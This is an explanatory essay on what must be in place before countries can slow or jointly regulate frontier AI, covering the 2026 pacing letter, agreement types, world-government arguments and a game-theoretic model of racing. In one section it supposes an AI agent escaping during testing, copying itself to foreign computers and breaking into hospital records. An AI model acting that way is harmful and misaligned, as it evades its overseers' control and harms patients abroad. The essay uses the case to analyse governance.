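# What must be in place before countries can slow or jointly regulate frontier AI, and the case for stronger global institutions

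## What a coordinated slowdown is, and why it needs arrangements in advance

A coordinated slowdown of frontier AI is an agreement among several developers or countries to advance AI capabilities more slowly than each could alone. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In 2026, the idea of a slowdown gained open support inside the companies that would have to slow down.

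In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), a short public letter, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this.

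The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the launch-day signatory list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed by the evening of launch day. The signatories are therefore a small minority of staff, weighted heavily towards senior people. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

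The signatories agree on less than the list suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they stay modest. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, says the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The letter is therefore good evidence that senior people at rival companies want the option of slowing down, but not that anyone can build the tools.

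Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants development to stop, reviewed the letter clause by clause and concluded that it understates the danger. He compared its opening statement, that a better future is "not guaranteed", to bridge engineers who disagree over whether a bridge has a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse but begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes. He saw little use in "security measures" once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also preferred that wording but thought that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop", which is probably right given the comments above. Soares was still glad that the letter exists.

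Politicians responded within weeks. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to coordinate among themselves. Their statement, on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), hands the task back to the people who had asked the government for help. The reaction from China was hostile, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that it included the phrase "Cold War tactic".

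### The technical background

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. A data centre houses the chips, often tens of thousands or more, and supplies them with power and cooling. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It roughly equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the running time. In a made-up but realistic example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Half as many chips would take 200 days to perform the same number.

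Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model acquires its general abilities from a very large amount of text and other data, mostly by learning to predict what comes next. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and by trial and error, often on tasks that a program can grade, such as coding and mathematics. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, attributes most of the newest capabilities to longer post-training on existing chips. If he is right, delaying only pre-training would leave much of AI progress unaffected.

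Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips, and a company with large data centres can run a great many copies at once. This makes automated AI R&D possible, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces their successors. Hammond's list of this work includes both stages of training, data generation, test design, and the search for better algorithms and model designs. When each generation speeds up the development of the next, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

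How far this has gone depends partly on the measure. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That share is only a loose guide to how much faster research goes. A more direct measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Amodei said the same month that models cannot yet build their successors without people, but may soon be able to.

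The United States and China matter most at the frontier in late 2026. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and xAI competing against them. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi. The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed US models by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes that estimate as its baseline but suggests adding two months, because US companies keep their best models in-house for longer.

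### What an agreement could require

"Slowdown" can mean several kinds of agreement. "Pacing", the popular term in 2026, is a mild form, and a "halt" is the strictest. A "pause" usually means a temporary halt.

Common safety tests are the least demanding option. Each developer would submit its models to the same tests, share the results, and hold back any model that fails. A developer whose safeguards keep up with its models would never have to slow down. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an early scheme in which developers pause together once tests reveal dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause in that event. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar scheme, in which a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series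 of capability thresholds. They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A limit on the rate of progress binds even a developer whose models pass every test. Such a developer might have to cap the compute it uses, reserve a fixed share for safety work, or wait before letting a new model help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Such limits can be modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that "progress will still seem fast". Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate still well above today's. Both want to prevent the much steeper acceleration that automated research could bring. ChinaTalk points out that withholding a finished model from the public does not count as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the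 company.

Under a ban on certain activities, a developer gives up one line of work and carries on with the rest. The best-known candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for a prohibition on building it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed the call. Another candidate is fully automated AI research. Amodei's proposals, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them, distinguish between AI that assists researchers and AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, so a developer would have to show where its own work passes from one to the other. A company that uses AI in nearly all its programming is somewhere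 between the two.

A full halt means that developers stop training more capable models. They could still run and sell existing models, but would have to find other uses for the chips and staff meant for the next one. In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt at once, quoting the companies' past promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow from 90 to about 50 km/h, but after the 14-day wait was announced, he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h.

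The dispute between Häggström and Amodei depends on whether safety work can catch up while capabilities are still growing. Extra months would help a good deal if it can, but they would only delay an accident if nobody knows how to make the next generation safe, however slowly it is developed.

### Why slowing alone may achieve little

Suppose one leading company stops training for six months and its rivals carry on. The world's most capable systems then arrive at about the same time as they would have anyway, but from a different company. The company that stopped has lost customers, probably some researchers, and part of its influence over how the industry handles risk. Its managers can foresee this, so they may keep training even if they would much prefer that everyone slowed down. Governments reason about rival countries in a similar way, but for them military power is also at stake. The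 amount of money involved makes slowing down even harder. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

Two AI companies have already paused or delayed some of their work. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its leaders later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost" and that they did not know whether other companies were working to comparable standards. They gave no figure, and a company has reasons to say that its caution set it back competitively. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News expects this to make up for part of the delay.

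Some people think stopping alone can be useful. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued after the summer's security incidents that a company that stops makes it easier for others to stop, and that the danger was already great enough to justify stopping without waiting for anyone. He added that this conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. A company that stops also removes the risk of an accident in its own data centres, whatever its rivals do.

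The United States as a whole may lose less by slowing down alone than people assume. ChinaTalk relies on estimates from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so on a simple reading each doubling adds a little over three months, and a US industry that gave up half its compute would lose about that much of its lead. Chinese companies also have less to copy when American ones release less.

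These estimates rest on limited evidence about distillation and on the assumption that more compute will keep improving capability at the historical rate. China's gap also appears to be smallest in AI coding, the skill that matters most for automated research. Even if the estimates are right, a lead of some months would allow a short or mild slowdown, but a halt lasting years would use it up.

The case for preparing early is that governments are slow to pass laws, train inspectors and learn to trust one another's reports, and automated research could leave them very little warning. Hammond expects that, once companies automate the whole research process, improvements that now take three to six months would arrive at least every 24 hours. This extrapolation may well be wrong by a large factor, but even a tenth of that acceleration would be too fast for any treaty negotiation. But Ilya Sutskever,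 chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, who signed the letter, warned in his comment on it that a bad implementation "can make things worse", and some opponents see any groundwork for an international deal as a step towards tyranny.

### Prerequisites and helpful conditions

A prerequisite is an arrangement without which an agreement could not be made or would not hold, while a helpful condition only makes the agreement easier. Legal power over AI companies is a prerequisite, because a government without it could sign a promise to slow them down but could not keep it. An emergency line between two governments is a helpful condition. They could keep an agreement without one, though they would be more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

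How much checking an agreement needs depends on what it asks developers to do. An agreement on common tests could work with fairly loose checking, because a developer gives up little by complying. A halt would need stricter checking, because one secret training run could put a violator far ahead, and nobody would stop without good reason to think the others had stopped too.

Supporters of pacing disagree most about whether China must take part from the start. Hammond would begin with a consortium of US companies, exempt from some antitrust rules, and leave China for later. Sutskever wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. If the compute estimates above are roughly right, starting with US companies could work for a brief or gentle slowdown, but a long or strict one needs both countries from the start.

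Someone preparing an agreement between countries would meet the arrangements in about this order:

1. **Reasons for rival governments to want an agreement.** A prerequisite, since no authority stands above them that could impose one.
2. **Shared evidence of risk, and channels for emergencies.** Governments need enough common evidence to justify the cost. The channels are a help.
3. **National powers over AI companies.** A prerequisite for every kind of agreement that governments make.
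4. **A definite rule.** The parties have to settle what they are limiting, above what threshold and until when, or nobody can tell whether a developer has broken it.
5. **Ways to check compliance in other countries.** A prerequisite wherever cheating would pay, and so for nearly everything stricter than common tests.
6. **An international body.** Two governments could manage a simple agreement between themselves. With more members and more technical rules, they come closer to needing one.
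7. **A response to violators and to countries that stay out.** The parties need some response from the outset; an elaborate system of penalties can come later.

The role of the international body is the most open to dispute. According to an older argument that is not specific to AI, government has to move to the global level as technology ties societies together. On that view, a strong global institution is necessary in its own right, and an agreement between two powers is at best a stopgap.

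## The argument that governance must grow as technology links societies

Plans for a single world government are much older than the technology that might make one necessary. In the early fourteenth century the Italian poet Dante wanted one monarch to rule the whole earth. His reason, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* quotes, was that a ruler who already owned everything would want nothing more, and would keep lesser kings content within their borders. It did not matter to him how far one kingdom's actions reached. In the modern argument, that reach matters most:

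1. Technology widens the circle of people whom a single actor (a person, a company or a state) can harm or help.
2. An authority that covers only part of the circle has little reason to count the harm that falls outside its borders, and no power over outsiders who cause harm inside them.
3. Some serious harm therefore continues unless an authority covers the whole circle.
4. So authority should widen as the circle does. Some authors go further and say that it will.

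An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. In a made-up example, lax AI safety rules are worth 10 to a country's economy and cause expected damage of 4 at home and 9 abroad. The country's government keeps the rules because the country gains 6 on balance, although the world as a whole loses 3. A government responsible for everyone would tighten them. But the foreigners could also pay the country to tighten them, and any price between 6 and 9 would leave both sides better off. A joint decision is therefore valuable, but a common government is only one way to reach it. If the foreigners paid, they would still need to check that the country had tightened its rules.

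### Authority should widen

Immanuel Kant stated the principle in a footnote to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, writing that all people who can influence one another "must stand under some civil constitution". He thought ships and camels had already brought peoples into so much contact that a violation of rights in one place was felt everywhere.

The footnote's logic implies that states should merge into one growing state of nations. Kant accepted that this was correct in theory but thought that states would refuse, so he proposed a league of free states that would expand gradually and protect its members' freedom without power to coerce them. He called it a "negative surrogate" for a world republic and admitted that war could break out again at any time. In a supplement to the essay, he wrote that separate states were still better than a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs the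 others. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a soulless despotism that finally collapses into anarchy. A republic that every country joined freely would differ from such a monarchy but face the same problem of size. Kant also expected trade and self-interest to push states towards peace, though not reliably enough for anyone to predict it, so he treated peace mainly as a duty.

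David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, had little patience with world constitutions. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he proposed that governments build international agencies task by task, each with the powers and members its task requires. An agency that manages a river needs only the countries along it, while one for air traffic needs nearly every country. Mitrany (1948) restated the idea in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* and complained that reformers would rather argue over a theory than work together on a problem. "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety," he wrote. Under his approach, governments hand over specific tasks without ever having to vote on giving up their sovereignty, and those tasks need not add up to a government.

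This suits tasks on which states want roughly the same thing. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), starts from violence, on which their aims often differ. In his account, people are secure only if they avoid two extremes: anarchy, in which nothing restrains violence, and hierarchy, in which nothing restrains the ruler. Technology has enlarged the area over which they must avoid both. His model is the founding of the United States, and he concludes that security now requires a world government whose parts restrain one another. In an interview, *Theory Talk #60*, he adds that the growth of machine power has spread domination as well as interdependence, and that this growth is accelerating.

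Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, describes how Deudney extends an argument by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that people without a government should submit to a common power because even the weak can kill the strong, but he exempted states because they are much harder to kill. Deudney replies that nuclear missiles have made states vulnerable too, so the case for a common power now applies to them. He calls global security arrangements "functional", meaning that they would serve people better, but he does not claim that they must come about.

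In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom extends the argument to technologies not yet invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom thinks that if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, people would have destroyed many cities, and governments would have resorted to extreme surveillance or lost control.

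He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

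Better policing could stop individuals, but it does little when the danger comes from states. Bostrom imagines a weapon that lets whoever strikes first win safely. Every state is tempted to use it, though all would be better off if none did. He lists AI among the technologies that might create such a situation, and thinks only effective global governance would reliably prevent the disaster. In his example of an engineered pandemic, one careless state is enough to endanger everyone, so a state that refused safeguards, even out of respect for privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

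This argument depends on the hypothesis, which Bostrom regards as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the case for global governance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Critics sometimes miss this condition. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only given an extreme kind of biological black ball.

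### Authority will widen

The journalist Robert Wright made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Nonzero* (1999). As Scialabba (2026) summarises the book, evolution makes both organisms and societies more complex, and complexity favours non-zero-sum strategies, in which both sides can gain from cooperating. This is a claim about a long-run tendency, but in his recent writing on AI, Wright treats the next step as one humanity could fail to take.

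Wendt claims that a world state is inevitable. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state would exist once countries stopped seeing one another as physical threats, treated an attack on one as an attack on all, and accepted binding joint decisions about the use of force. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and rely on national armies. He thinks the European Union would qualify if it were completed and extended to the whole world.

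Two pressures drive the process. People and groups want recognition, meaning that others accept them as equals whose rights they must respect. Meanwhile states without a common authority face a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. The resulting arms races make war ever more destructive. Wendt describes five stages, each unstable except the last:

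1. **A system of states.** States treat one another as enemies with no rights, until one conquers the rest or they exhaust themselves.
2. **A society of states.** They recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, which cost more as weapons improve.
3. **World society.** They settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has a duty to help if a state turns aggressor.
4. **Collective security.** They defend one another, but any member can leave and rearm.
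5. **A world state.** No member may make war on its own, and members can enforce one another's rights.

States may skip stages or slip back. Wendt guesses that the last stage will arrive in 100 to 200 years, but his argument does not depend on the date. An asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent the last stage from arriving. Wendt (2015) returned to the thesis in a talk at Hiram College.

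Wendt's world state differs from Kant's league largely in that it could stop members from seceding, whereas the league depends on their continuing consent. Wendt thinks a world state without this power would be unstable.

### From need to institution

Wendt gives two reasons why a shared need for an institution might not produce one. First, nuclear powers can deter one another by threatening retaliation, so they may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Second, Hobbes was telling people to obey a state that already existed. Where there is none, each party may want a common power but not trust the others enough to disarm first. Even if they create a joint force, its members will still need protection from one another.

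Wendt's answer is the desire for recognition. Weaker countries and groups will keep demanding enforceable rights, and the spread of dangerous weapons will let them threaten the great powers (his examples are North Korea and al-Qaeda). Rational great powers will then prefer common law to permanent danger. But a great power could also respond by improving its defences, keeping the weapons out of weaker hands, or attacking. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon objects that inevitability contradicts the approach Wendt is best known for, in which people make international politics and could make it differently.

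The historical record supports Wendt's argument less than it first appears to. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. Much of this consolidation came through conquest, which is not a viable way to unite nuclear powers. And the number of states rose in the twentieth century, when weapons and communications were improving fastest, because colonies became independent. Wendt replies that people who have won recognition can later join a larger union by consent. That is possible, but a theory in which both mergers and break-ups count as progress is hard to test.

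Nuclear weapons gave governments as clear a reason for common authority as they are ever likely to have. Many of the scientists who built the first bomb favoured international control of atomic energy, but governments did not agree on it, and the 1946 American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. At the peak of the Cold War there were about 70,000 warheads. Yet no country has used one in war since 1945, and Bostrom counts only nine nuclear states, partly thanks to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. The need for a world authority did not create one, but partial arrangements helped contain the danger, and luck may also have played a large part.

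Even if Wendt is right that a world state is coming, one that arrives in a century or two would be far too late to provide the option of slowing frontier AI if companies automate AI research within years.

### Conflict and withdrawal

Closer ties can also lead to domination or to countries choosing to isolate themselves, and Kant described both. He condemned the commercial states of Europe for treating a visit to a foreign land as conquering it, and for bringing soldiers into India under the pretext of trade. He praised China and Japan for restricting the entry of such visitors, so he would not have been surprised by a country that cuts itself off from foreign technology.

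A government that isolates its country can keep out merchants more easily than missiles, viruses and software. It also gives up the benefits of contact, which few modern economies can do without for long. Strong control at home does not make states safe from one another either. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its population.

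If anything, this strengthens the need for joint decisions, but it also gives reason to doubt that closer contact will make those decisions easier to reach. Two countries whose networks are open to each other have more to gain from common rules, but also more ways to hurt each other while they negotiate.

### Tyranny without a refuge

The principled version of the fear that an international AI deal would lead to tyranny is that no one could escape a bad global government. People who live under a bad national government can sometimes flee, dissidents can publish from abroad, and neighbouring countries show that life can be different. A global government would leave no outside country to offer any of this. Bostrom himself calls it a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured it, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime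 might never permit experiments that could show a better way.

AI makes the danger of tyranny more concrete. Dictators used to need large numbers of loyal people to watch everyone else. Bostrom describes a possible defence against easy mass destruction in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems flag suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The same system would also be very useful to a tyrant. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world as vulnerable as Bostrom suggests, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, people would be accepting a risk of tyranny for very little benefit.

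Wendt first replies that a despotic world state would not last, because the people it refused to recognise as equals would struggle until it broke up. By his own account, however, most people in 1945 still lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects. Those empires eventually fell, but some had lasted for generations, even though they had no automated surveillance and faced rivals outside their borders. His second reply is better. Sovereign states already use force on foreigners who have no say in it, and he asks to whom the United States is accountable for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Many people outside the great powers could reasonably prefer a common authority to that. But other states limit what a great power can do today, and a world state would have no other states to limit it.

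Deudney proposes to answer the objection with a union designed so that its parts restrain one another. Nobody has built such a union on a global scale, and it is not clear how countries could form one without either a lot of violence or one country taking charge.

The weight this objection deserves depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well. Suppose a global authority would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 4% but add a 3% chance of lasting tyranny. The authority would be worth having only if devastation is more than half as bad as lasting tyranny. Someone who starts with a 1% chance of devastation would reach a very different answer.

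The authority's powers also matter. A body that may only inspect data centres has no means to jail dissidents, but one that ran the most capable AI systems while everyone else was forbidden to build them would be much closer to the universal monarchy Kant feared. Internal safeguards could reduce the risk, but they would have to work without outside help.

### Distance from citizens

A global authority could serve people badly even if it never became tyrannical. Bostrom expects that some people would see it as less legitimate than a national government, and that it would be more prone to bureaucratic paralysis and to drifting from what the public wants. A citizen of a country of 10 million people would have one eight-hundredth as much say in an authority governing 8 billion as they have at home.

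Wendt points out that large democracies already have this problem and that it does not make them unstable. They elect representatives and leave local matters to local government. He adds that people also accept a government because it protects their rights or makes them better off, so democracy is not the only source of legitimacy. This is true of many governments, but an efficient autocrat could use the same argument to justify staying in power.

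Global control of frontier AI would give some citizens more influence and others less. A Kenyan citizen today has no vote on how a company in California or Hangzhou trains its models, so even a small say would be an improvement. An American citizen can vote for politicians who regulate the leading companies, and would lose some of that influence to foreigners. The United States and China would have the most to give up, and a strict agreement would not work without them.

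### Smaller arrangements

Many scholars who accept the need for wider authority do not want a state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay on the subject's return to mainstream scholarship, reports that some scholars favour a formal world state and others a much looser system. *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It*, a P2P Foundation reply to Wendt, argues that the stable outcome is a global network of governance that adapts as conditions change. In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century* (2015), the sociologist Martin Shaw argues that a "global state" of sorts has already begun to form around the Western countries, led by the United States, and the international institutions they largely dominate. He calls this development highly contradictory. It also has an obvious gap for governing AI, because China is outside the Western group.

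Wendt regards federations and networks as transitional because, in his view, nobody can hold a great power to account for violence without a monopoly of force. That is a serious problem for preventing war, but it matters much less for setting technical standards or sharing warnings, which states do without a common army.

Whether partial arrangements are good enough depends largely on how the harm arises. Carbon emissions add up from many sources, so an agreement that covers most of them prevents most of the damage, and Bostrom thinks it tolerable if a few polluters slip through. In his pandemic case, a single source is enough to cause the harm, so an agreement that covers 95% of laboratories leaves the world exposed to the other 5%. Frontier AI carries risks of both kinds. The harm from ordinary AI-assisted fraud adds up over many cases, while a single escape from control would be enough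 if the AI system could not then be stopped.

### The argument applied to AI

Robert Wright (2026), in *The future arrived this week*, applies the argument to a specific model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said had found previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and could usually build a tool to exploit them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to companies that maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Google. Some people suspected marketing hype. Wright thinks a large exaggeration would have come out, because Google had access to the model and, as a competitor, would gladly have exposed it.

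So one American company decided who could use the model to find and repair security flaws in software used all over the world. Whether by luck or judgement, its decision seems to have been responsible. But people in other countries had no part in it, and they would have had none if the company had chosen less responsibly.

Wright concludes that no nation can feel safe from AI-assisted viruses, cyberweapons or destructive AI agents unless it has "some confidence that things are under control in other nations". He thinks existing treaties are valuable but inadequate because few are global, many lack enforcement, and they tend to weaken over time. He wants more ambitious institutions and new norms, which he thinks countries will sustain only if they fight one another less often. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss the same pairing of international governance with a wider moral outlook in a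 *Scaling Laws* podcast about Wright's book *The God Test*. Wright's proposal is demanding, and a narrow agreement on AI would be easier to reach if it did not have to wait for a more peaceful world. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they were enemies.

Proposals for a global AI institution were already circulating in 2023. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected AI treaties eventually, and that *The Economist* had proposed an agency modelled on either the International Atomic Energy Agency or the gentler body that deals with civil aviation. Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (2026) argues that because governing artificial general intelligence will be so complex, work on it should start as soon as possible.

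Wright quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wants the United States and China to collaborate because criminals and terrorists with such tools could threaten each country more than the two countries threaten each other. But Wright also reports that other observers look at the same facts, see no realistic hope of deep cooperation, and want America to race harder. The commentator Noah Smith relayed a question about why the US government had not used Mythos to hack China before the announcement, and people in Beijing have presumably wondered the same thing.

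### An AI agent that crosses a border

Suppose a company in country A trains an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to find weaknesses in software. During a test, the agent gets onto the internet. It copies itself to rented computers in country C and breaks into hospital records in country B.

Country A could have prevented the attack by requiring better containment. A company in A pays for containment, but much of the damage falls in B, so A's government has less reason to be strict than if all the victims were its own voters. It still has some reason, because the agent could just as easily have attacked hospitals in A. National rules can therefore provide some protection even if governments care only about their own citizens, and they provide the most in large countries that would suffer much of the damage themselves.

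Once the attack is under way, B can disconnect its hospitals and block traffic, but only A can order the company to shut down the original system and hand over its records, and only C can seize the rented computers. B's officials also have to judge whether they face an accident, a crime or an attack by A's government. Wright warns that a nation that feels insecure about a rival's hacking powers may read ambiguous evidence as an attack and respond accordingly. A quick explanation from A could prevent that, but only if B has some reason to believe it.

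The three governments would benefit from a common containment standard, a duty to warn and help one another, and a way to confirm what happened. They could write all of this into an ordinary treaty. If 30 countries had companies or computers that might be involved, it would take 435 separate agreements to cover every pair, so a single shared treaty would be far more practical, and it would still not require a world government.

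How many countries must cooperate depends on who can get hold of such agents. If A's company has published the agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and one country without controls could shelter the attackers. If only two countries can train such agents and both guard them well, an agreement between those two would address most of the danger while their lead lasts. The short gap between American and Chinese models suggests that such a lead may not last long.

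The problem is hardest when A's government sent the agent on purpose. That government's promise to help is then worthless, and B can only defend itself, threaten retaliation or appeal to an authority strong enough to coerce A. The argument for a world state is most persuasive in this situation, although a great power would also be least willing to accept one here.

### How far the argument reaches

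The argument shows that governments need to make some decisions jointly when actions in one country can seriously harm people in another who cannot protect themselves alone. Frontier AI already poses this kind of risk in cybersecurity, if Anthropic's claims about Mythos are broadly right, and it may come to pose more dangerous ones.

Treaties between a few countries may be enough where few countries can cause the harm, so the argument does not show that the world needs a government. It also does not support any particular body. Which AI tasks would need a global body depends on how far each danger spreads and whether a single failure is enough to cause disaster. The argument also gives a government no reason to give something up when its rivals might not. In the made-up example at the start, the foreigners could offer the country enough to make a deal worth accepting. The United States and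 China would each have to find something comparable to offer the other.

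## What would make rival governments want an agreement

When two countries are racing to build more capable AI, the most valuable thing each can offer the other is to slow down. A government will agree to this only if it expects to benefit more from a joint slowdown than from racing. That depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is, what it hopes to gain by winning, and how much it trusts the other side to keep its word.

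### A two-country example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to slow down or race, and we score the outcomes with made-up numbers, where higher is better. If both slow down, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

Neither government knows what the other will do, so each considers both possibilities. If the other country slows down, a government gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the other country races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, so both governments race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not help, because each government would do better by breaking its own.

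Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 10. The expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which comes off every result except the one in which both slow down. Each government then faces these payoffs:

| Own choice | Other country slows | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 2 | −1 |

Racing still scores 1 point more than slowing down if the other country races, but it now scores 1 point less if the other country slows down. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

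To find out how confident, let p be the probability that the other country slows down:

- Slowing brings 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average.
- Racing brings 2p − 1(1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average.

Slowing is better when 5p − 2 is greater than 3p − 1, that is, when p is above 50%. A government that puts p at 60% expects 1.0 from slowing and 0.8 from racing. At 40%, it expects 0 from slowing and 0.2 from racing, so it races, even though it would much prefer that both slowed down.

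The same calculation works for other levels of danger. If x is the expected loss from the catastrophe, slowing is best when p, a government's confidence that the other side will slow, is above 1/x. A 40% chance of catastrophe makes x equal to 4, so a government needs only 25% confidence. At a 12% chance it needs 83%, and at 10% or less no amount of trust is enough. Fear of the technology can therefore make up for some distrust of the rival, but both governments must be afraid. One that puts the danger at 5% will race however much it trusts its rival, and a rival that knows this will race too, even if it puts the danger at 20%.

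The size of the prize also matters. If racing alone were worth 10 rather than 4, a government that fully trusted its rival would still race unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 70%. Leaders who believe the winner takes everything are therefore very hard to persuade.

The result also depends on how the risks combine. The example assumes that a second racer makes the race no more dangerous. If each racer adds an independent 20% risk, two racers create a 36% risk, and each expects a payoff of 1 − 3.6 = −2.6. A country that slowed down while its rival raced would expect −2, which is a smaller loss. Slowing would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, which supports Geoffrey Irving's view that a developer can have good reason to stop alone.

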